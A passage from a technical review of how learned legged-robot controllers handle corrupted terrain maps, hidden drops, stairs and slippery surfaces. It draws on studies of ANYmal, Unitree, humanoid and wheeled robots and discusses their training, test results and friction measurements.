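Like Lee and colleagues, Miki and colleagues used privileged learning, but their student policy also received terrain heights, which the simulator had corrupted:

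height given = true height at a shifted point + e_point + e_foot + e_episode + e_outlier

The simulator redraws e_point for every sample point and e_foot for every foot at each time step. It keeps e_episode constant for a whole episode, and occasionally adds a large outlier. The sizes of these errors depend on which of three map conditions the simulator picks, both at the start of an episode and partway through:

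| Probability | Corruption | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Small errors | A map in normal use |
| 30% | Large offsets shared by all points around a foot | Position drift, or ground that yields |
| 10% | Large random errors at every point | Hidden ground or a failed sensor |

The simulator also divides the terrain into patches and gives each patch its own height offset. Crossing between patches prepares the robot for walking off a path into deep snow. In all these conditions, the simulated ground is still there, but its height differs from the height the student receives.

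The student combines its two kinds of sensing in a gated belief encoder. A belief state is a set of numbers that summarizes what the network has inferred about terrain, friction and other things it cannot measure directly. At each time step t the encoder computes:

b′_t, m_{t+1} = RNN(p_t, l_t, m_t)

α_t = sigmoid(g_a(b′_t))

b_t = g_b(b′_t) + α_t ⊙ l_t

Here p_t is the proprioceptive input, l_t is a list of 96 terrain features computed from the corrupted heights, and m_t is the memory that the recurrent network (RNN) carries between steps. The small networks g_a and g_b process the intermediate result b′_t. The sigmoid turns each output of g_a into a number between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each entry of the gate α_t therefore scales one terrain feature before it enters the final belief state b_t, from 0, which blocks the feature, to 1, which leaves it unchanged.

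The terrain features also enter the recurrent network in the first line, so the gate does not block the map completely. The network has to learn to discount those features there too.

The student must copy the teacher and also form a belief state from which a decoder can reconstruct the true terrain heights, friction and contact forces. Researchers can use the same decoder on the real robot to see how the belief state changes during a walk.

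For comparison, Miki and colleagues trained another student without the gate. On simulated blocks of varying height, the gate reduced the error in the reconstructed terrain by 36 per cent when the map was good, but by only 5 per cent when it was very noisy. The gate therefore mainly helps the robot use a good map. The robot's tolerance of bad maps probably comes from its memory and the corrupted training data, since students without memory did worse and could not reconstruct friction and the other hidden quantities.

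### Foam, clear acrylic and a slippery platform

Miki and colleagues then tested the real robot on obstacles that its sensors would misread, including an opaque foam block. The map showed the block as a solid step, and the robot prepared to stand on it. When the foam gave way under the foot, the decoded terrain height dropped. The height stayed low after the foot had left the foam, which shows that the encoder's memory retained the correction.

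The sensors did not accurately measure a block made of clear acrylic plates, so the robot walked as if on flat ground until a foot struck the block. The decoded height then rose, and the robot changed its gait and stepped up. It also went up and down two stairs with its sensors covered.

The last obstacle was a raised, slippery platform. A slippery surface can ruin an elevation map because ANYmal's position estimate relies partly on its legs. The software treats a foot on the ground as stationary and uses the joint angles to calculate how far the body has moved relative to it. If a foot slides back 5 cm while the body stays where it is, the software records 5 cm of forward motion that did not happen and places the next sensor measurements 5 cm too far forward. The edge of a step then ends up in the wrong map cells, and new measurements of it no longer match the old ones.

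A policy that depended entirely on this map could place the next foot on the wrong side of the edge, slip again and make the map worse. ANYmal avoided this loop. After it stepped onto the platform, the decoded friction fell and the robot took quicker steps. While the map was unstable, the policy relied on proprioception.

Snow can start the same chain of events. Feet slip in it, which shifts the map, while the cameras return either no depth or the height of the snow's surface. The robot still climbed snow-covered stairs without a failure.

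The decoder shows the correction as it happens, so these tests are good evidence of the mechanism. They are weaker evidence of reliability, because Miki and colleagues describe what happened on each obstacle without giving a success rate.

Later studies have measured the effect of drift on controllers that rely more heavily on a map. *Learning Locomotion on Discrete Terrain via Minimal Proximity Sensing* (2026) compared a policy using an elevation map with one using small distance sensors on the feet. As the error in the robot's estimated motion rose from zero to four times the usual training level, success fell much more for the map policy. For two-legged robots, *Now You See That* (2026) attributes misplaced feet and falls directly to accumulated map errors, especially in running, jumping and stair climbing.

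### An hour on the Etzel

The longest single test was a 2.2 km loop on the Etzel, a mountain in Switzerland, with 120 m of climb and slopes of up to 38 per cent. The robot crossed wet rock and high steps on the way up. It descended through a forest with tangled roots and very slippery ground, and vegetation above it sometimes caused severe errors in its map.

ANYmal reached the summit in 31 minutes, four minutes faster than the time on the official sign. It finished the loop in 78 minutes, compared with the 76 minutes a hiking planner lists for people. It did not fall. People stopped it to refit a detached shoe and to swap batteries. Both stops count as interventions here, although neither was related to how the controller handled the ground.

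One hike without a fall does not establish a low fall rate. Even a robot that fell 1.4 times per kilometre on average would complete the loop without a fall about one time in twenty. The other outdoor walks add evidence for a low rate, and the same controller later covered more than 1,700 m underground without a fall. A hiking trail has continuous ground almost everywhere, so the Etzel hike provides little evidence about gaps and edges.

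### Why touch cannot replace a missing floor

According to Miki and colleagues, cliffs and stepping stones are dangerous because the edge hides the ground beyond it. The map therefore has no heights there, and the policy acts as if the surface continued.

The geometry is simple. Suppose a sensor is at height H above the ground and at a horizontal distance x from an edge, and the ground beyond the edge is lower by D. The ray that just grazes the edge reaches the lower ground at a distance

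L = x D / H

past the edge, and everything nearer is hidden. With the sensor 60 cm high and 60 cm from the edge, a 20 cm step hides 20 cm of ground and a 3 m drop hides 3 m. In the first few centimetres past the edge, where the next foot will land, the map is equally empty in both cases.

The policy handles this gap as if the terrain were typical of its training. It was trained on rough ground, boxes, steps and stairs, without chasms or isolated stepping stones. Lower ground was nearly always within reach of a leg, so continuing to walk usually worked. At a real cliff, the triggering condition is an edge that hides a deep drop. This condition activates a performance insufficiency in the sensing and an omission in the training specification.

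When a foot hits the acrylic block, the joint angles give the obstacle's height, so the robot can correct a wrong estimate. A foot over a drop touches nothing, and at first the robot can't tell a shallow dip from a step down or a cliff. Reaching further down is the right response to a dip or a step, but the body keeps moving while the leg reaches. At 1.2 m/s, it travels 24 cm in a fifth of a second, which brings more of its weight over the unsupported leg.

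The same ambiguity caused the robot to retreat from downward steps by mistake in Kadokawa and colleagues' trials. They add that a real collapse may be harder to escape among high steps, because the robot may need the same leg movements to negotiate the step and to make up for the lost support.

In *PointWalker*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) measured how well a policy performs without sensing the ground. They trained versions of the policy with different terrain inputs for the X30, a 55 kg quadruped from Deep Robotics. The table gives success rates in simulation at the highest difficulty, with 200 trials per entry.

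| Terrain | Blind | Height map | Raw lidar points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 84.1% | 97.2% | 96.3% |
| Stairs | 82.6% | 86.7% | 93.2% |
| Gaps | 18.5% | 82.4% | 86.1% |
| Balance beams | 11.7% | 89.1% | 92.7% |
| Stepping stones | 6.4% | 75.8% | 83.8% |

All versions had trained on gaps and stepping stones, so the blind policy's low scores there were not due to a lack of training. Its scores dropped much less on slopes and stairs, where the robot can feel the ground with its feet.

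Touch could still warn a robot if it tested the ground before putting weight on it. Miki and colleagues suggest that a policy that estimated its own uncertainty could probe with a foot in this way. The other feet would have to support the robot while it probed, so it would lose much of the speed that the map provided.

### Getting out of an unseen pit

Touch can still help after a misstep if the hole is small enough for the other feet to support the robot. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied this case on ANYmal in *Resilient Legged Local Navigation*. They kept the controller of Miki and colleagues for the legs and trained a second policy to send it velocity commands ten times a second. In training, half of the obstacles and pits in the simulator were left out of the robot's map.

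When every pit was hidden in simulation, this navigation policy reached its target in 93 per cent of trials. The success rate was 57 per cent both for a conventional planner using the same walking controller and for a copy of the navigation policy trained with every hazard visible. When all pits were visible, all three succeeded in at least 98 per cent of trials. The higher success rate with hidden pits therefore came from training on hidden hazards, and the walking controller could not compensate for a planner without that training.

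In a laboratory, the real robot put a foot into a pit that was missing from its map. The navigation policy reacted as the foot went well below the mapped surface, commanding sideways motion until the robot was out and then guiding it to the target. With the conventional planner, the robot did not recover, probably because the planner's map still showed clear ground ahead, so nothing triggered a change in its command.

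Even the wrong map helped on pits, where the policy did worse when Jin and colleagues withheld the terrain heights around the feet. Withholding them made little difference on obstacles. They suggest that joint and body readings are enough to detect a collision but too slow to detect a missed step, while a foot below the mapped surface shows at once that the map is wrong.

The policy has two stated weaknesses. It does not handle kinds of map error that were absent from training, and it always avoids areas that the map marks as impassable. The robot could therefore stop at a trench that the map wrongly shows in a metal floor, even though the walking controller would have crossed that floor.

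Ren, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *VB-Com*, object that controllers with a belief encoder had not shown fast recovery from a step into an unseen gap. This matters more for humanoids, which have less time to recover than quadrupeds. Their system for the Unitree G1 and H1 humanoids has a perceptive policy and a blind one. Two other networks use recent joint and body readings to predict how much reward each policy would earn over the next short period. The perceptive policy normally controls the robot, but the blind policy takes over when its predicted reward is higher or when the predictions fall below a threshold.

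These predictions don't use the cameras or lidar, so a bad map cannot corrupt them. They change only after the body has begun to move abnormally, so the switch helps the robot recover from a bad step but does not prevent it.

### Keeping unseen ground uncertain

A map can help at an edge if it distinguishes ground the sensors have measured from ground they haven't. On a Unitree Go2, *PGTT* (2025) stores a mean height and a variance for each map cell, but it fills holes with a median of heights because holes can destabilize its policy. This is sensible on a flat floor, but at the edge of a platform it could extend the platform into empty space.

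Zhang, Klemm and colleagues (2026), in *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding*, instead pass the uncertainty to the policy. On ANYmal D, a neural network predicts a height and a variance for each cell from every new camera frame. When the network guesses the height of a hidden cell many times in a row, ordinary statistical averaging understates the uncertainty because it treats the guesses as independent measurements. If each guess has a standard deviation of 20 cm (a variance of 0.04 m²), averaging ten of them with an equally uncertain starting value would give a standard deviation of about 6 cm, even though no camera has seen the ground there.

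Zhang and colleagues avoid this false confidence by letting the new estimate either replace the old one or leave it unchanged. If s² is the variance of the new estimate and s_old² that of the old one, they first set

ŝ² = max(s², ½ s_old²)

and discard the new estimate if it is much less certain than the old one, unless its own uncertainty is low. Otherwise the new estimate replaces the old one with probability

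P = (1/ŝ²) / (1/ŝ² + 1/s_old²)

When the variances are equal, P is one half, and the variance stays at 0.04 m² whichever estimate is chosen. The variance falls only when the camera gets a better view, so repeated guesses about a hidden cell do not make it look safe.

The policy also trained on beams, gaps and stepping stones with a lower floor between the supports. The floor was solid in half of these terrains. In the rest, it appeared in the map but could not bear weight, which discouraged stepping on it.

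The real ANYmal D crossed a 19 cm wide beam and two rows of stepping stones with 20 cm height differences. When a misstep tilted some loose stones, it recovered by using its knees.

Simulated tests with other mapping methods showed why the uncertainty matters. One method, a network that stored information from earlier views, predicted a continuous floor under the robot's feet while it was on sparse supports in front of a high platform. The robot misstepped and could not recover. A conventional map left holes where a box blocked the view, and the robot failed to climb the box, even with perfect position estimates and no sensor noise.

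Zhang and colleagues state that their controllers are not designed for high grass or snow. With Miki's controller, the robot walked through both but may step off a cliff. These limits are related because a robot in snow should discount a map that conflicts with what its feet detect, while a robot on stepping stones has to follow the map closely, since it cannot find the next stone by feel. Zhang and colleagues propose combining the two kinds of controller in one policy that recognizes which situation it is in. Appearance alone would not be enough to tell. *CART* (2026), a learned layer that sends commands to a separate walking controller, addresses cases such as snow lying over grass by comparing camera images with how the ground responds underfoot.

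### Depth and lidar without a map

Some recent controllers don't use an elevation map. In *LiDAR Signals for Robot Locomotion*, Liu, Tong and colleagues (2026) convert the last tenth of a second of lidar measurements into a small image of distances around the robot. Position drift hardly matters over such a short time. The researchers compared this input with depth images and an elevation map on a Unitree Go2, in 20 real trials for each obstacle. Each entry gives the success rate in simulation, then on the real robot.

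| Terrain input | 0.9 m gap | 0.45 m step | 0.4 m hurdle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevation map | 95% / 35% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 5% |
| Depth images | 85% / 40% | 95% / 35% | 100% / 75% |
| Lidar distance image | 90% / 60% | 90% / 55% | 100% / 100% |

Liu and colleagues say the map failed because of drift and because the step and the hurdle hid the surfaces behind them. The gap stayed visible to the lidar, which would explain why the map was more accurate there. The depth camera produced unstable pixels around the edges of objects, and the robot often lifted its front legs too early or too late.

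The comparison puts elevation maps at a disadvantage because the policy that used one had trained on complete and perfect maps, without the corruption that Miki and colleagues added. It shows what happens when training leaves out map errors, a problem that the simulated scores did not reveal. The lidar policy was also sensitive to how closely the simulation matched the sensor. When Liu and colleagues trained it with evenly spaced beams instead of the lidar's real scanning pattern, its average success rate on the robot fell from 71.7 to 26.7 per cent, although it still succeeded in at least 90 per cent of simulated trials.

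Open steel grating poses the opposite problem to snow, because it can support a robot but lets much of the lidar light through. A map with one height per cell turns the mixture of bars and gaps into false heights. For PointWalker, Li and colleagues simulated grating that supported the robot's feet but let lidar through its gaps. The resulting policy took the real X30 up steel-grating stairs. A version trained with only solid stairs stalled at the bottom but did not fall. Li and colleagues caution that their policy can cross only terrain captured in the current lidar points, so it has no information about ground hidden behind an edge.

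Light and dirt can still disrupt camera-based controllers. The ANYmal D in *Parkour in the Wild* (2025), which uses depth images without a map, coped with tall grass, reflective surfaces and direct sunlight on rubble piles at rescue training sites. These results are qualitative, and the paper notes that the policy's precision could still improve.

In *PROOF*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a policy for the Go2 that can shut off its camera input. The policy estimates how uncertain its terrain features are, and a gate passes either all of them or none. Miki's gate can also pass features at partial strength. Wang and colleagues avoided this because their teacher had trained only with full terrain features or with none, so partial values would be unfamiliar inputs. To stop the gate from flickering, they made it close when its score drops below 0.5 and reopen only when the score reaches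 0.8.

In simulation with heavily corrupted images, the robot succeeded in 95 to 100 per cent of trials on rough ground, slopes and stairs of medium difficulty. When the teacher trained without blind practice, the success rate was zero on every terrain.

Wang and colleagues left gaps, beams and high platforms out of this test, because a robot that has lost its view of such terrain has no other way to work out its shape. When the gate closes, the robot keeps walking blind. On a loading dock or a raised walkway, an operator would need a separate rule that halts the robot when the camera input becomes unreliable.

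## Stairs and high steps

A robot that has lost its camera view can often still climb a staircase, because every tread is solid and within reach of a leg. But it has to find each step by bumping into it, and a bump can stall the robot, topple it or break a joint. Perception prevents most of these collisions, but robots still fall on steps they have detected.

### How stairs make a robot fail

When a robot climbs stairs, its swinging foot has to rise above the next tread before it moves forward. If the foot rises too late, the toe catches the riser, the vertical face of the step. The leg stops while the body keeps moving, so the robot stumbles or stays pinned against the step.

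A foot that clears the riser can still land on the edge of the tread, with part of the sole over empty space. Only a narrow strip of the sole then carries the load, and the foot may slip off or tip.

A quadruped also has to clear each step twice, first with its front legs and then with its hind legs. When the hind legs reach the step, the body is tilted and more of its weight is at the back. The step is then under the robot, where a forward-facing camera cannot see it, so the controller depends on a map or on memory.

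On the way down, a blind robot reaches for ground at the level of its other feet and finds none. It drops until the foot hits the next tread. If a mass m falls through a height h and the leg stops it over a distance s, the average force on the leg is

F = m g (1 + h/s)

For a 17 cm step and a leg that compresses by 3 cm, this force is almost seven times the robot's weight. The actual force is normally lower because the other legs carry part of the load, but it still increases with step height.

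Some blind controllers use the collision with a riser as a signal to step up. *CTBC* (2025) describes a two-legged robot with wheels for feet that starts lifting a leg when a wheel touches a riser. A learned policy controls the climb, guided by a pre-set lifting motion. The real robot climbed stairs with 16 cm and 20 cm risers. In simulation, a version with neither the contact trigger nor the pre-set motion failed on even the easiest obstacles.

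Knowing exactly where the treads are doesn't prevent all of these failures. In *Mind Your Steps*, Montenegro, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for the Booster T1 humanoid that receives a target position for each footstep. In simulation, the robot climbed five steps, crossed a landing and went down five more. A planner supplied targets that matched the stairs, so errors in terrain sensing could not cause the falls. Each table entry gives the number of successes, falls after hitting a riser and falls from lost balance in 100 trials.

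| Tread length | 10 cm riser | 12 cm riser | 13 cm riser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 76 / 19 / 5 | 56 / 39 / 5 | 12 / 70 / 18 |
| 32.5 cm | 100 / 0 / 0 | 74 / 22 / 4 | 6 / 80 / 14 |
| 35 cm | 99 / 1 / 0 | 89 / 7 / 4 | 19 / 58 / 23 |
| 37.5 cm | 100 / 0 / 0 | 88 / 8 / 4 | 46 / 23 / 31 |

On short treads, most falls began with a foot hitting a riser. Montenegro and colleagues explain that the foot must rise almost vertically on these treads, so a small placement error is enough to cause a collision. Longer treads leave more room for error but require longer strides. On the highest steps, more of the falls came from loss of balance.

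The policy's training included height changes of up to 15 cm, so every riser in the table was within range. Yet on 35 cm treads, one extra centimetre of riser height cut the success rate from 89 to 19 per cent. An operational design domain that specifies only a maximum step height would not capture this drop or the effect of tread length.

Turning makes stairs even harder. The same policy succeeded in 14 per cent of trials on a spiral staircase with 12 cm risers and 30 cm treads, compared with 56 per cent on the straight staircase, even though the spiral course had no descent.

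### ANYmal with and without a terrain map

Miki and colleagues measured how much a terrain map helps by comparing their perceptive controller with Lee and colleagues' blind one on the real ANYmal. They commanded the robot to walk at a fixed velocity toward wooden steps between 12 and 36.5 cm high. Each controller had ten trials at each height, and a trial succeeded if the robot got over the step within five seconds.

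The blind controller's success rate fell at a step height of 20 cm, where the front legs often got stuck against the step. Even when the front legs got onto the step, the hind legs often did not. With the perceptive controller, the robot reliably climbed steps up to 30.5 cm high. It raised its front feet before touching the step, then leaned its body forward so that the hind legs could swing over.

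When the perceptive controller failed at steps up to that height, it usually sidestepped the obstacle. At steps above 32 cm, the robot hesitated to walk forward. Miki and colleagues attribute this hesitation to training, in which such steps were at or beyond the robot's physical limits and usually lowered the reward. Both behaviours count as failed trials, but they are much safer than falling. However, sidestepping on a narrow staircase could take the robot over an open edge, a risk the test did not examine.

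The two controllers also followed a fixed path over a ramp, a 20 cm platform, a pile of 20 cm blocks and a staircase with 17 cm risers and 29 cm treads. The perceptive controller completed the course without help. The blind controller got stuck at three obstacles, and the researchers had to lift and push the robot each time. This report counts these events as interventions without falls.

Miki and colleagues add that their robot can take stairs sideways, diagonally or while turning. They contrast this with Boston Dynamics' Spot, whose user guide at the time told operators to switch on a stair mode and line the robot up with the stairs.

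To test how ANYmal handles stairs when its map fails, researchers covered its sensors and sent it up and down two steps. When a front foot hit the first riser, the robot raised its estimate of the terrain height and climbed the rest with a changed gait. On the way down, its front feet landed hard, but its hind feet landed softly because the robot had by then felt the drop with its front feet and knew to lower its hind legs.

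A perceptive controller that loses its map can therefore still manage a short staircase, but with a collision on the way up and a hard landing on the way down. Two steps are too few to show whether the robot could do the same over a full flight.

### Stairs that were easier in the simulator

A policy can also succeed on simulated stairs by exploiting a feature that real stairs lack. Miki and colleagues found one such feature in their first terrain model, which used a height map. A height map joins neighbouring grid points with a sloping surface, so a riser becomes a very steep ramp. If the points were 2.5 cm apart, for example, a 17 cm riser would lean back about eight degrees from the vertical.

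The policies learned to exploit these slanted risers and then performed poorly on the real robot. Presumably a toe that pushed into the slanted face slid upwards, whereas a real riser would have stopped it. Miki and colleagues fixed this by building the simulated stairs out of boxes, which have vertical sides.

Stair edges cause a similar problem. *Hiking in the Wild* (Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) points out that reinforcement learning favours short, energy-saving steps, which often end on the nearest edge. A simulated foot can stand there because the simulator simplifies contact physics, but a real foot often slips.

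Their remedy for the Unitree G1 humanoid was a penalty on feet that come down near edges. Software finds the sharp edges in the simulated terrain and surrounds them with a forbidden region. The simulator then tracks a set of points inside each foot and subtracts from the reward an amount proportional to

Σ d_i (v_i + ε)

where d_i is how far point i has entered the region, v_i is its speed, and ε is a small constant that keeps the penalty above zero for a foot at rest. Scraping an edge at speed therefore costs more than resting on it.

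Zhu and colleagues compared policies trained with and without the penalty. In the table, the supported area is the average share of the sole that rests on the terrain.

| Test | With edge penalty | Without edge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Upstairs, simulated success | 100% | 100% |
| Upstairs, supported area | 77% | 68% |
| Upstairs, real robot | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Downstairs, simulated success | 99.95% | 99.82% |
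| Downstairs, supported area | 67% | 50% |
| Downstairs, real robot | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The real failures were barely predictable from the simulated success rates, but they were predictable from the supported area. When the robot went downstairs without the penalty, half of each sole was over the edge on average. There were few real trials, but all six failures occurred with the same policy, which would happen only about one time in fifty if the penalty made no difference.

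Ordinary stair training may also leave out open stairs, which have treads but no risers. A foot can pass through the gap between two treads, which may trap the leg. *StairMaster* (2026) tested several learned controllers for the Unitree Go2 on such stairs in simulation. Robots running the existing controllers got their legs trapped, crawled under the staircase or drifted off sideways. One of these, a camera-based parkour controller, failed every trial even after retraining with rewards designed for open stairs.

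StairMaster's own policy succeeded in 97.5 per cent of trials on stairs inclined at 55 degrees and in 86.5 per cent on a mixture of stairs. The triggering condition here is the missing riser. It does not change the height or depth of the steps, so a site survey that recorded only those dimensions would not show it.

### A small robot that fell down every step

The same staircase is a bigger obstacle for a smaller robot. ANYmal stands about 70 cm tall and the Unitree A1 about 40 cm, so a 17 cm riser is about a quarter of ANYmal's height but more than 40 per cent of the A1's. The step leaves the A1's legs little room to swing on the way up, and the robot tends to topple forward on the way down.

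Agarwal, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision*, trained a controller for the A1 that uses a single forward-facing depth camera and builds no elevation map. A recurrent network keeps a short memory of what the camera saw, which the robot needs once a step is beneath it. This memory was sometimes wrong, causing the robot to miss a step, but it usually recovered and kept walking.

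The policy also learned to swing each leg outwards from the hip to get the foot past the step despite the lack of space, a movement that nobody programmed. This let the robot manage stairs with steps up to 24 cm high, although its hip joints are only 28 cm above the ground.

Agarwal and colleagues compared this policy with a blind one on real stairs. With the camera, the robot completed every trial up and down the stairs. With the blind policy, it climbed a few steps but never reached the top. It completed every descent, compared with 70 per cent for the blind RMA policy on trail stairs with the same model of robot.

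The blind policy achieved its perfect score by learning to fall onto each tread, steady itself and fall again. During these trials the impacts dislocated the robot's right rear leg at the hip. The training reward included penalties meant to prevent hardware damage, but a robot that cannot sense the edge of a step has little chance to lower itself gently.

Success rate measures only whether the robot reached the bottom, not this damage. A robot that steps down softly and one that drops 17 cm at every tread get the same score. The damage can also build up over many runs, so a short test may end before anything breaks. A leg could then fail partway down a later flight, with people below the robot.

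The dislocated hip also falls under both car standards. The broken joint is a hardware fault, but its cause was a functional insufficiency, because every part was working when the policy began to make the robot drop onto the treads. A test that recorded landing speed, peak joint torque and repairs as well as completion might find this problem before the joint failed.

In simulation, Agarwal and colleagues also tested a policy trained on noisy elevation maps, using the noise model from Miki's work. On stairs it travelled 7 metres on average before falling, compared with 17 metres for the blind policy and 31 and 42 metres for the two versions of the camera policy. The 7-metre result seems to conflict with ANYmal's success on stairs with corrupted maps.

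Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the gait explains the difference. ANYmal's controller starts from a built-in stepping motion with a nominal foot lift of 20 cm, which the network adjusts, so the foot is already high when the map is wrong. The A1 is too small for such a motion, and its student policy had only imitated a teacher that could see every step, so it never learned to find stairs by touch. The explanation is plausible, but no experiment tested the A1 with a built-in gait or ANYmal without one.

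### Walking, running and skipping steps

A faster robot has less time to correct a foot that is about to hit a riser. *Perceptive Behavior Foundation Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly compares speeds on a simulated G1. The policy reproduces recorded human movements and uses an elevation map to adapt the footsteps to the terrain. Each entry below is the success rate over 30 trials on a six-step staircase.

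| Movement | 5 cm risers | 10 cm risers | 15 cm risers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Running | 87% | 73% | 30% |

A 15 cm riser was therefore a triggering condition only when the robot was running. A trial also counted as a failure if the robot stayed up but strayed too far from the recorded movement, so the 70 per cent of trials that failed may not all have been falls. Across all the terrains and movements in the study, fewer than half of the failures were falls.

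Robots can run up stairs more reliably than this. In *FastStair* (2026), the humanoid LimX Oli climbed 33 steps, each 17 cm high, at the Canton Tower in 12 seconds, reaching 1.65 m/s near the top. At high speed it began to climb two steps per stride, a behaviour that also emerged from training.

Oli could fit its stride to the staircase, which probably explains much of the difference between the two robots. The simulated G1 had to keep the timing and order of footfalls from a human running on flat ground, and could make only local changes to where its feet landed. A single speed limit for stairs based on either result could be misleading, because the risk depends on whether the controller can change its stride.

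Delaying the map has a similar effect to moving faster. When Wang and colleagues delayed it by a fifth of a second, success over all their terrains fell from 94 to 83 per cent. Success was 69 per cent with the map blanked out and 58 per cent with its heights shuffled between cells, so a wrong map was worse for this policy than none. Miki's policy was trained on corrupted maps to avoid this.

Another option is to let the robot disobey its speed command. Su, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *LIPM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Stable and Perceptive Locomotion in Bipedal Robots*, trained the LimX TRON1, a two-legged robot with a depth camera and small, point-like feet. The core of their reward is

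r = r_stable + r_stable × r_speed

The term r_stable is close to one when the robot is well balanced and drops towards zero as the robot tips or sways. It multiplies r_speed, the reward for following the commanded velocity, so an unbalanced robot gets almost no reward for matching that velocity. With the usual weighted sum, a robot could lose its balance and still get the full speed reward.

Su and colleagues defined good balance using the linear inverted pendulum model, which treats the robot as a single mass on a weightless leg. The model gives the position the mass should have, relative to the supporting foot, for the robot to reach the commanded speed. The stability reward drops as the robot's actual centre of mass moves away from that position, or as its body rolls and pitches.

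On simulated stairs with 20 cm steps, the robot stayed upright for ten seconds in 80 per cent of trials with the full method and in 41 per cent without the stability reward. Simply adding the two rewards, without giving balance priority, also lowered success. The loss was greatest at high commanded speeds on stairs and slopes.

### Edges hidden by grass and stairs missing from the route

Su and colleagues also took TRON1 outdoors, where it crossed a grassy slope that led to stone stairs. Dense grass at the bottom interfered with the depth camera, and the robot stepped on the edge of a stair. It shifted its posture, regained its balance and climbed the remaining steps.

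The grass and the edge together were the triggering condition. Either alone would probably have been harmless, because the camera could have measured a bare edge and grass over flat soil would not have tipped the foot. One recovery is weak evidence of how often the robot would fall there. It also may not apply to humanoids with flat feet, because a long sole can hang over an edge in ways a point foot cannot.

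A robot can also have trouble on stairs if it is running the wrong policy. Matsuzawa, Irie and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W*, trained two blind policies for the Go2-W, the wheeled quadruped that Kadokawa and colleagues used in their collapse trials. The rough-terrain policy climbs well but overheats the hip motors on long trips. The flat-terrain policy lifts its feet regularly to spread the load between joints, but its training included fewer upward stairs.

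In simulation, the flat-terrain policy succeeded in at least 90 per cent of climbs on steps of up to 7 cm, and the rough-terrain policy on steps of up to 23 cm. Both came down steps of every height tested, up to 25 cm. With the flat-terrain policy, the real robot could descend a staircase of 13 cm steps but not climb it. With the rough-terrain policy, it went up and down that staircase and managed a single step of 24 cm.

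Like the A1, the Go2-W completed descents more easily than climbs. The test counted only distance covered without a fall, so the robot's good results on descents don't show how hard it landed.

Matsuzawa and colleagues used both policies on a 2.8 km route through Tsukuba, Japan. The route had three sets of stairs, including eight steps of about 20 cm on unpaved ground covered with leaves and twigs. The robot finished all six autonomous runs. People intervened in two of them, once to remove a traffic cone and once because of an oncoming vehicle, but never on the stairs.

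The robot changed policy at stairs that the researchers had marked on the route in advance; it did not recognize stairs itself. An unmarked upward staircase is a potential triggering condition for this system because the robot would reach it using a policy that cannot climb 13 cm steps. The same could happen if the robot misjudged its position and changed policy too late. In either case, both policies would be working as trained, and the insufficiency would be in the method for choosing between them.

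## Ice, oil and other slippery surfaces

Terrain maps do not show friction, so a robot usually detects oil or clear ice when a foot slides. Whether it then falls depends on how it is moving as well as on the surface, because a floor that is safe at a slow walk may be too slippery for a quick stop.

### How much friction a movement needs

A foot on firm ground holds its place as long as

F_side ≤ μ F_normal

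where F_side is the sideways force at the contact and F_normal is the force pressing the foot into the ground. Friction usually drops a little once sliding starts, so the foot grips again only after the sideways force has fallen below a new, lower limit.

The same rule gives the least friction that a whole robot needs. If it walks down a slope of angle θ and slows at a rate a, its feet together need

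μ ≥ tan θ + a / (g cos θ)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A robot standing still on a 38 per cent slope, the steepest on ANYmal's hike up the Etzel, needs μ of at least 0.38. On level ground, stopping from 1 m/s in half a second needs about 0.2. If μ is only 0.1, the same stop takes at least one second and half a metre. On a 5 per cent downhill slope it takes two seconds and a metre, and on a 10 per cent slope the robot cannot slow down at all.

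Turning also uses friction. At μ = 0.1, a robot moving at 1 m/s cannot make a turn with a radius of less than about a metre. Halving the speed cuts both this radius and the stopping distance to a quarter, so a speed limit is a strong protection on a slippery floor.

These figures are minimums, and real robots need more friction. In *Walking on Roofs*, Dettmar and Roennau (2026) dragged a rubber foot of the Unitree Go2 quadruped across a common German roof tile and measured an average μ of 1.14 on its flat parts. In theory, that is enough to stand on a slope of 49 degrees. The robot lost its stance at 27.6 degrees, where the theoretical minimum μ is only 0.52. Walking uphill at a commanded 1 m/s, it often fell at 25 degrees.

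Dettmar and Roennau give several reasons for the gap. When the robot faces uphill, its hind legs carry more weight, so the front feet press less firmly and slip first. The controller also pushed off as it would on flat ground, which put too much sideways force on the feet. Many slips began at the small steps between rows of tiles, even when the test roof was level. The robot used the manufacturer's standard walking mode, not its newer "AI walking mode", so these angles do not apply to learned policies, although the weight shift affects any controller.

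### Friction under robot feet

Few robot studies report the friction of their test surfaces. In *Online Friction Coefficient Identification for Legged Robots on Slippery Terrain*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) measured it by pulling a standing quadruped sideways with a spring scale until it began to slip. *SlipSense* (Liu, Cheah and Chuah, 2026) gives approximate values for a laboratory floor and for vinyl sprayed with WD-40, a lubricating oil. *When to Waddle* (Gu, Oke and colleagues, 2026) reports values for a small two-legged robot on rubber and on slippery polyethylene.

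| Surface | μ | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Dry roof tile, flat part | 1.14 | Dettmar and Roennau |
| Ordinary test surface | 1.0 | Kim and colleagues |
| Laboratory floor | about 0.8 | Liu and colleagues |
| Rubber floor | 0.45 | Gu and colleagues |
| Acrylic board with boric acid powder | 0.19 | Kim and colleagues |
| Polyethylene sheet | 0.12 | Gu and colleagues |
| Vinyl with WD-40 | about 0.1 | Liu and colleagues |

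Each value applies to one pairing of foot and floor, so a robot with different feet may get more or less grip on the same surface. The table has no entry for ice or wet steel because none of these studies measured them. Ice would need more than one entry because it is usually more slippery near its melting point than at much lower temperatures.

### When friction changes during a walk

A robot that stays on one slippery surface can adopt a cautious gait. Moving from a dry floor onto oil is harder, because the robot arrives with a gait suited to the dry floor and has little information about the oily surface until it slips.

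If a foot presses down with 40 newtons and pushes sideways with 8 newtons without sliding, the coefficient of friction, μ, must be at least 0.2. The joint readings would be the same whether μ was 0.25 or 1.0. Once the foot slides, the sideways force equals μ times the normal force, and the robot can work out μ from its own motion.

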